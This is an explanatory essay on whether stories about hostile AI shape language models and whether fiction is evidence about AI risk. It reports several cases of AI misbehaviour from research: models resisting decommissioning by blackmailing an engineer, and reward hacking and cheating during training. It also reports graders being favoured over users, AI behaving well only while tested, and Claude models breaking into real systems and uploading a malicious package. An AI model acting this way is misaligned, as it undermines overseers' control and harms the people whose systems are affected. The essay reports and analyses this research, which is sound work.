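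These stories were written for the experiment and added at the end of the model's training, when new text seems to have the most effect. Novels scattered through trillions of words of training data may have far less effect. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has suggested that the problem could become much worse once models begin to classify themselves as superhuman, because what they have learned about superhuman AI is much darker. A system that described itself as a superintelligence would have more in common with the Blight than today's assistants do.

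### Rewards as the cause

Real AI misbehaviour often resembles what people had already written about. Their writing may have influenced the models, their predictions may have been right, or researchers may notice only the behaviour they expect. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AIs with a will to survive reveal more about people than about language models.

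If the writers were right, the most likely reason is that rewards in later training produce the behaviour without any influence from stories. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning can lead a model to deceive people or exploit flaws in how its work is scored. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) suggests that models may also avoid being switched off simply because they are pursuing tasks. This is the off-switch problem again, and it can arise in a model that has never read about HAL. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article argued that AIs misbehave, both in novels and in reality, because it serves their goals.

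The reasoning that models write while deciding how to act doesn't settle whether they learned bad behaviour from stories. One model that chose blackmail reasoned that its goal was to serve American interests and that it couldn't do so once decommissioned. A model would reason this way whether it was pursuing a goal or imitating the AI in a thriller.

Kutasov and colleagues put several versions of a small Claude model through reinforcement learning. The models' behaviour improved, which the team took as evidence that rewards were not the cause of the bad behaviour. But the training used only tasks meant to make the models harmless, so it could hardly show whether rewards for finishing coding tasks, for example, would have made them worse. OpenAI's experiment is more informative because it rewarded mathematics, coding and reasoning. During that training, alignment improved on every conversational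 test except blackmail.

A better experiment would vary the text and the rewards separately. Researchers could train one model with text about misbehaving AIs and one without it, then give both the same rewards for completing difficult tasks. If both models began to resist being switched off, and to the same degree, the rewards would be responsible. If only the model trained with the text resisted, and did so before it received any rewards, the text would be responsible. If that model resisted only after the rewards, the text and the rewards would both have contributed.

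Researchers could test this much more cheaply by rewriting the scenario in which a model blackmails an engineer. Suppose the model does so in 60% of trials. In one new version, the researchers turn the emails into dull office records but keep the affair and the threat to the model's goal. In another, they keep the original drama but add that the replacement system will pursue the same goal equally well. If the blackmail rate falls to 10% in the first version and stays at 60% in the second, the model was mostly following a story. If the results are reversed, it was mostly protecting its goal.

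The two causes can also work together. In a 2025 experiment by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, a model that learned to cheat during training also became misaligned in other ways. The wider misalignment disappeared when the researchers used additional documents to break the association between cheating and bad behaviour in general, as *Alignment midtraining for animals* explains. The model learned to cheat from the rewards, and what it had learned from text apparently determined which other behaviours came with the cheating.

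### Filtering the text or adding better stories

Developers could leave text about villainous AIs out of the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining* this helped, but much less than adding good examples. Once the team had added those, filtering made little further difference. After assistant training, misaligned choices fell only from 9% to 7%.

Filtering also has drawbacks. A model that knew nothing about the dangers of AI could not help researchers study them or advise a government on them, and it might not recognise temptations. Removing fiction would also mean losing valuable training material. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) suggests that novels contain an unusually high density of examples of people changing their beliefs and misunderstanding one another, which non-fiction tends to summarise.

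Filtering out stories about evil machines would miss other text that can affect a model's behaviour. The harmful characters in *Story Imprinting*, for example, were human. Owain Evans, an AI researcher whose interview Qureshi summarises, has found that models can combine individually harmless clues into a much broader character. Descriptions of AI's users can also affect behaviour. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a model on documents claiming that people mostly use AI to exploit others. In a game where it could entrust up to $10 to another player, the model sent an average of 8 cents to a person with a record of exploiting partners, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Training on text about misaligned AI did not reproduce this pattern.

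The case for filtering training data is stronger for some research than for fiction. Alek Westover of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wants to leave out discussions of security measures, because an AI that had to work out for itself how to get round those measures would be more likely to make a mistake that people could catch.

As a compromise, developers could label stories of harmful AIs as bad and train the model not to imitate them. The model could learn to recognise similar stories that nobody had labelled, whereas a filter may have to catch about 90% of the bad examples to work. But the model would still know how to act like a harmful AI, and an unusual prompt might make it do so. Someone would also have to decide how to label a story like *2001*, which clearly presents HAL's killings as a disaster.

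The other proposal is to add many stories about well-behaved AIs to the training data. The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has suggested giving an AI a million of them, and one organisation received a $5,000 grant to explore an AI fiction publishing house. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic got encouraging results, but they don't know which features of their stories made the difference, and they don't expect such training to stop a model from learning to cheat when its rewards encourage cheating. OpenAI warns that documents of this kind might make models better at recognising a test without improving their behaviour outside it.

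Only language models could write so many stories, which creates another risk. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that models can pick up violent tendencies from other models' text, even when the text never mentions violence. A million cheerful stories could therefore pass on violent tendencies that people reading them would not notice.

Developers can try to improve a model's behaviour without using stories. Anthropic has also trained models on documents that explain the rules it wants them to follow and the reasons for them. Jagadeesh and colleagues rewarded a model directly for beneficial behaviour in realistic situations, and it improved on dozens of tests, including tests in areas the training had not covered.

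Asking novelists to stop writing about hostile machines would achieve very little. Thousands of such stories already exist, one more would barely add to the training data, and a developer worried about a book could leave it out. An article in Transformer notes that a thorough filter would have to remove that article too.

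## Whether a story can be evidence about AI

A language model trained on novels may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. People can make a similar mistake by reasoning from an invented event as if it had happened. Yudkowsky described this mistake in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He wrote that more than half the time when he brought up advanced AI, the first thing he heard was a mention of *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots.

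Yudkowsky had also caught himself treating fiction as evidence. Somebody had argued that Vinge didn't expect links between brains and computers to make people much more intelligent, because Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced character in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware and was crippled. Then he realised that he was using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about technology. He could properly say only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, possibly for reasons unrelated to what Vinge expected to happen.

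### Why stories make poor forecasts

Writers choose events that will entertain people. In a 2002 paper that Yudkowsky quotes, Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly goes extinct, without warning and without being replaced. Such an ending may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots, but it would be dull to watch. Bostrom used the term "good-story bias" for judging a scenario likely because it makes a good story. Correcting for it means lowering estimates for exciting disasters and raising them for boring ones, which Bostrom thought might increase the estimate of total risk. Someone who finds Skynet ridiculous may therefore have rejected only a dramatic version of the danger.

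In 2006 Robin Hanson drew attention to John Cramer's list of similar distortions. Cramer is a physicist who also writes science fiction. A story needs suspense, so no technology in it can be powerful enough to settle everything at once. The future has to resemble the present, or readers will get lost. The plot has to follow a few people, although real revolutions involve thousands. The characters can't be much more intelligent than the author, a point Campbell had made to Vinge in the 1960s. Cramer thought that science fiction writers working under these constraints had an unimpressive record of predicting the future.

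Yudkowsky doubted that readers could fix the problem by correcting for each distortion, because a story contains no probabilities. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% probability and a black discus from Stonehenge with 45% probability. A novelist has to choose one weapon, and one version of every other detail, whereas a forecaster can give probabilities or say "I don't know".

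Each specific development that a writer adds makes the whole story less likely. If a plot depends on ten developments, and each has a 70% chance of happening given the ones before it, the chance of all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. People tend not to notice this, because a short label such as "the Matrix scenario" makes the ten developments sound like one. The same arithmetic applies to *AI 2027*, which follows a single path to each of its endings. However, its authors also ran tabletop exercises that could turn out differently each time.

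Before anyone has gathered evidence, a film can also determine which questions people ask. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like Spielberg's *A.I.*, and either answer would have accepted that the future would be like a film. Someone who starts from *The Matrix* thinks of marching robots and asks who will win, and is less likely to ask how many different kinds of artificial mind are possible or how much depends on the way people build the first ones. Yudkowsky compared this framing to a host introducing one of the speakers in a gun control debate as a "shooting freak".

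He thought that films shape people's expectations much as experience does. After seeing three zebras, a person expects the fourth to be like them. After seeing a few Borg, the cold cyborgs of *Star Trek*, they may expect anyone with a computer in their brain to be unfeeling, though nobody has ever met a Borg. Few viewers believe that *The Terminator* is a prophecy, but when they point out that a very intelligent AI led to nuclear war in the film, they are treating the story like something that happened in a distant country.

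Part of Yudkowsky's case rested on priming experiments, in which glimpsing a single word seemed to affect people's later judgements. Psychologists have since failed to reproduce several well-known priming results. Young and Carpenter found that reminding Americans of films about killer robots made no significant difference to the sample's views on autonomous weapons. Yudkowsky may therefore have overestimated how much films harm people's judgement. His logical point, that an invented event is not an observation, doesn't depend on whether films affect people.

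### Ninety-eight bits

Yudkowsky put a rough figure on how much work people skip when they start from a film. He measured evidence in bits, where each bit doubles the odds that a claim is true:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × 2^(bits of evidence)

He called the idea that AIs will put people into capsules, as in *The Matrix*, a 100-bit proposition. This means roughly that it is one of 2¹⁰⁰ (a 31-digit number) equally likely possibilities. Evidence worth 98 bits would bring the odds to 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Five more bits would bring them to 8 to 1, or about 89%. Nearly all the evidence is therefore needed to make the claim worth discussing, and very little to decide whether it is true. Anyone who opens a conversation by asking whether AIs will put people into capsules is behaving as if somebody had already found the first 98 bits, though the scriptwriters had not found them.

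The figure of 100 is an illustration, and the right number depends on how detailed the claim is. "People will lose control of very capable AI" covers an enormous range of futures. If it covered one in every 32 possibilities, five bits of evidence would be enough to make it about as likely as not. The argument therefore counts strongly against a film's plot but much less against the general worry behind it.

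A story can be weak evidence for a claim if its author would have been less likely to write it had the claim been false. Suppose a well-informed novelist has a 60% chance of writing about a machine takeover if takeovers are a real danger, and a 50% chance if they aren't, because such novels sell anyway. The novel's existence would then multiply the odds that the danger is real by 60/50, or 1.2. This is about a quarter of a bit of evidence, enough to raise someone's confidence from 50% to about 55%. A thousand such novels wouldn't add up to 250 bits, because novelists borrow from one another.

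Even the quarter of a bit is information only about the novelist's opinion, which readers can often get more directly. Vinge explained what he expected in a 1993 essay, which, unlike a novel, didn't need heroes who survive. A commenter on *Learning from counterfactuals* (2020), a LessWrong post about what people learn from invented experiences, saw no reason to treat fictional evidence differently from real evidence, as long as people don't confuse what each is about. That rule is sensible, but under it *A Fire Upon the Deep* is excellent evidence only about the Blight and Vinge, not about any AI that exists.

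### Insight without evidence

If most of the effort lies in finding a claim worth considering, fiction might still help. Wei Dai, a cryptographer whose design for digital money preceded Bitcoin, made roughly this reply in *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight* (2010). He accepted that fiction can't provide much evidence but argued that it can provide insight. He listed several insights that had greatly influenced his life, all from *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Dai's account is therefore better evidence of the influence of Vinge's fiction than Yudkowsky's, because the passage that gave Yudkowsky his vocation was Vinge's commentary on a story.

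Dai pointed out that a perfect reasoner with unlimited computing power would have no use for insight, because it would already have considered every possibility. People can consider only a few, so an insight is often a possibility that a person had never thought about and that deserves more than a negligible probability.

Suppose an AI passes 100 safety tests in a row. An inspector has considered only two possibilities, that the AI is safe or that it misbehaves in a tenth of all tests, and began by thinking them equally likely. An AI of the second kind would pass all 100 tests only about once in 38,000 attempts, so the inspector is now more than 99.99% sure that this one is safe. A second inspector has read about the Blight and adds a third possibility, that the AI behaves well only while people are testing it. If this inspector gives the third possibility 5% at the start and divides the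 rest equally between the other two, then after the tests:

chance that the AI is pretending ≈ 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.475) ≈ 9.5%

Further tests of the same kind will hardly change that figure, so the second inspector has a reason to look for a different kind of test. The inspector has this reason because the novel added a possibility to the list. But the novel gives no reason to start from 5% rather than 0.5% or 50%, so the inspector would have to get that number from somewhere else.

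One reader who replied to Dai said the shape-shifting robot in *Terminator 2* had given them the idea of an agent that pursues its goal with complete efficiency. The same reader admitted that a really efficient robot would have shot its target as soon as it had a clear view, and that Skynet could have sent a nuclear bomb instead. They had taken an idea from the film and ignored nearly everything that happens in it, which is probably the safest way to use a film. A false insight can feel just like a true one, as another reader found with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. They had thought it offered an amazingly useful new perspective, but later decided that it had mostly made them paranoid.

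One commenter replied that novelists should not be doing this job at all. In a sane world, the commenter argued, people would learn about the future from serious analysis of what could happen, whereas novelists look for a barely plausible setting that would make an entertaining story. The commenter saw this as the difference between the Terminator and the machine that makes paperclips. Another person agreed, but had thought that most people would never have met such ideas if they had waited for serious studies. That was a good defence of Vinge's novel in 1992, when few people were studying the dangers of superintelligence, but it is weaker now that about a thousand people do so for a living.

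### Stories as models

Dillon and Craig (2022) go further in *Storylistening*, arguing that governments should collect "narrative evidence" and use it alongside other kinds. Sarah Dillon is the literary scholar who interviewed British AI researchers about their reading, and Claire Craig is a former science adviser in the British government. Their argument concerns the cognitive value of stories, rather than their power to persuade or arouse sympathy. They say stories can frame a problem, inform a group's sense of identity, serve as models of the world and help people anticipate the future. In a later paper, Dillon, Craig and Tasker describe two projects that gathered narrative evidence, one for nuclear policy and one on future uses of space.

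Like stories, scientific models leave out most of the world and contain things that don't exist, such as Forgan's network of 500 stars with predatory probes. But Forgan could change the settings, run the equations again and discover something he hadn't decided in advance. If Vinge had rewritten *A Fire Upon the Deep* with a weaker Countermeasure, he would have had to decide the result himself.

Stories work better as models when readers can check the steps. Vinge's very short story about a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than its keepers includes exact numbers, and anyone can work out from them that escape would take longer than Vinge implied. The story is useful because it gives readers something definite to calculate, and the calculation is what supports their conclusions.

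Stories are also better evidence about people than about machines. A health ministry that planned to use AI in hospitals could learn from popular films what some patients will be afraid of, even if the films are wrong about AI. But the films would not help the ministry decide whether those fears were justified.

### Two robots discuss humanity

Yudkowsky kept writing fiction about AI after warning people against using fiction as evidence. "On Fleshling Safety" (2025) is a 23,000-word debate between two robots, Klurl and Trapaucius, whose names recall the inventors in Lem's *The Cyberiad*. He recommends reading it as non-fiction in a fictional frame, so it is a good test of his warning.

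Long ago, Trapaucius put some simple self-copying chemicals on a planet. When he last visited, 20,000 years before the story begins, the planet had creatures with stone axes and bows. He is certain that these "fleshlings" are harmless, because only a nuclear explosion could damage the robots' ship and fleshling arms are too weak to spin a centrifuge and refine uranium. Klurl replies that a clever creature would find another source of energy. The robots also argue about whether fleshlings will obey their makers. Trapaucius thinks minds are naturally obedient, while Klurl thinks minds can work in far too many other ways for anyone to count on obedience. When they arrive, the planet turns out to be present-day Earth.

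Humans in the story are meant to represent AI, and Trapaucius a complacent developer. One LessWrong reader accused Yudkowsky of covertly using fictional evidence, arguing that Klurl is right only by coincidence. In the reader's parody, Twoicus fears that a random number generator will produce 8,888,888,888, and Oneicus gives a series of silly reasons why it won't. The machine then produces that number. Twoicus has rebutted every argument and been proved right, but the fear was still unreasonable.

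Another reader defended the dialogue, arguing that Klurl's examples aren't fictional, because humans have really done these things, and that Klurl mostly says Trapaucius can't rule them out. The two readers then discussed when a story's outcome is fair. A story in which someone prays and then wins the lottery is misleading, even though people do both, but a story in which someone takes a woodworking class and then builds a table isn't. The defender observed that people can tell these stories apart only because they already know how often each thing happens. If so, a story can't teach readers how likely its outcome is, because they must already know that to judge whether the story is fair.

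The dialogue succeeds against claims that something is impossible, because a single real case refutes them, and weak-armed creatures did build centrifuges. But it can't show that the danger was likely. If Trapaucius had seeded a thousand planets and three had produced nuclear weapons, he would have been wrong to say that it couldn't happen but right to bet against it on any one planet. Yudkowsky could still have set his story on one of the three. Klurl remarks that one can sometimes do better by saying "I don't know". Yudkowsky had said that no novelist can use those words, and he knew what was on the planet even though his character didn't.

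A further objection was that Trapaucius does not represent the people who trust today's language models. Few of them believe that obedience comes naturally to any mind. They believe that developers have trained these particular models, which learned from human writing, to follow instructions well enough for practical purposes. Finding out whether they are right requires testing the models.

### Whether the fear is only fiction

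Yudkowsky warned people not to believe something because it happened in a film. Some critics of AI safety come close to the opposite mistake of disbelieving something for that reason. An essay from the American Social Science Research Council compares warnings about AI with older prophecies of the apocalypse. It concludes from the similarities that policymakers needn't take much notice of the warnings, and treats them mainly as evidence of old, buried fears.

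Heffernan (2024), in *Orga is not Mecha*, traces the AI industry's talk of dangerous superintelligence to fiction and calls the fear irrational, since fiction is not science. She also argues that people worry about autonomous machines as a psychological defence, so that they don't have to admit responsibility for the damage a resource-intensive industry does to society and the environment. Her main example is Stanley Kubrick, who consulted computer scientists for *2001*, a film that went on to influence their field. By the 1980s, when he was working on *A.I.*, progress in the field had slowed and faith in technology had faded. Heffernan argues that this time he treated AI as a dark fairy tale, about a company that keeps trying to turn machines ("mecha") into living things ("orga") during a climate crisis.

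Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accepts that fictional AIs can be useful metaphors in a thought experiment, but denies that they can support a forecast, because writers designed them for popular entertainment. Yudkowsky would agree. Grba also suspects that many predictions about superintelligence would mean the same with "magic" or "deity" in place of "superintelligence".

An idea that comes from fiction can be true, but the fiction is not evidence for it. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a 1914 novel by H. G. Wells that described atomic bombs. The next year, Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he soon began to worry about what Germany might do with it. His fear had a root in fiction, and atomic bombs turned out to work, but the novel was not evidence that they would. Wells's bombs went on exploding for weeks, which real ones don't. The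 evidence came in 1939, when physicists found that a uranium atom releases spare neutrons as it splits.

A belief's origins do matter when nothing else supports it. If a thousand people fear AI only because they saw the same film, their fear is not evidence that AI is dangerous. But anyone can check the calculation in which a machine does better by disabling its off switch, even if they have never seen a film. Heffernan's history is also an incomplete account of where the fear came from, because Good supported his prediction with an argument about machines that design better machines.

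Another weakness of her psychological explanation is that it works equally well in reverse. Someone could say that people who laugh at the danger are defending themselves against a frightening thought. Neither explanation bears on what an AI will do. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, which surveys sceptics' objections and tries to answer them, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) at least decline to guess whether the sceptics have hidden motives.

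Grba's better arguments concern the predictions themselves. He sees no reason why software built to pursue a fixed goal would decide to make domination its ultimate purpose. This is a good objection to Skynet, but AI safety researchers mostly worry about a machine that seeks power as a means to some other goal. Grba also points out that superintelligence would be a unique event, so nobody can check predictions about it against earlier cases. That is true, and it should make people less confident in reassuring predictions too. He also notes that large AI companies benefit from the fear when they argue that only firms with strong internal controls should have a licence to build such systems. This is a reason to examine their claims carefully, but a warning can be true even if the company giving it profits.

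Fear of superintelligence could distract people from present harms even if the danger is real. The present harms Grba has in mind are the energy and materials that AI consumes and the flawed systems already in use. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that nobody has to choose, because work on building safe machines also helps with present problems. That doesn't settle the matter, because money and officials' time are limited. Better evidence comes from three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, which Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published in 2025. Headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, and immediate harms concerned them more throughout. The experiments don't show how such headlines affect the way governments and companies spend their money.

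### The evidence researchers offered in 2026

AI safety researchers used to rely mainly on arguments and analogies, which made it easier to dismiss their concerns as science fiction. They can now also cite the behaviour of real systems.

In July 2026 Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a study of whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what people want or what its grader rewards. The two usually look the same, because graders are supposed to reward what people want. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from several stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader preferred one thing and its users or developers another. If a model is taught that the grader prefers short answers and users prefer long ones, the length of its answers shows whose preference it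 follows. The later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

This result also bears on whether models misbehave because they have read about misbehaving machines. All the versions had learned from the same text before the run began but had different amounts of reinforcement learning, so the rewards are the likelier cause of the change. However, the run included no safety training, and the researchers had introduced the conflicting beliefs themselves. A model that tries to please its grader is also very different from one that tries to seize power. The experiment supports one early step in the argument for AI risk, that training can give a system aims its developers didn't intend.

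Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four unplanned incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models gave too little weight to signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In effect, they treated real events as invented ones, which is the reverse of the mistake Yudkowsky described.

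The models showed no hatred of people and no wish to survive, so the incidents are not much like *The Terminator*. They raise concerns held by both sides of the dispute about distraction. The break-ins were a present harm, and the faulty set-up was a human error of the kind Heffernan wants people to take responsibility for. But the models' recklessness also worries people who expect far more capable systems.

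A catastrophe would require several steps beyond these findings, and each added step makes the whole sequence less likely, as it does with a film's plot. Suppose that training must produce unintended aims, developers must miss them, companies must deploy the system widely, the system must gain more power than people can take back, and it must use that power disastrously. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is about 33%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 3%. Other routes to catastrophe may exist, and they would raise the total probability.

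The 2026 evidence bears mostly on the first two steps. It makes unintended aims look more likely, but whether it suggests developers would miss them is less clear. Anthropic found and disclosed the four incidents, which is modest evidence that people can still catch such behaviour. But it found no attempt at concealment in any of them, so they show little about how well it would detect a model that was trying to hide its behaviour.
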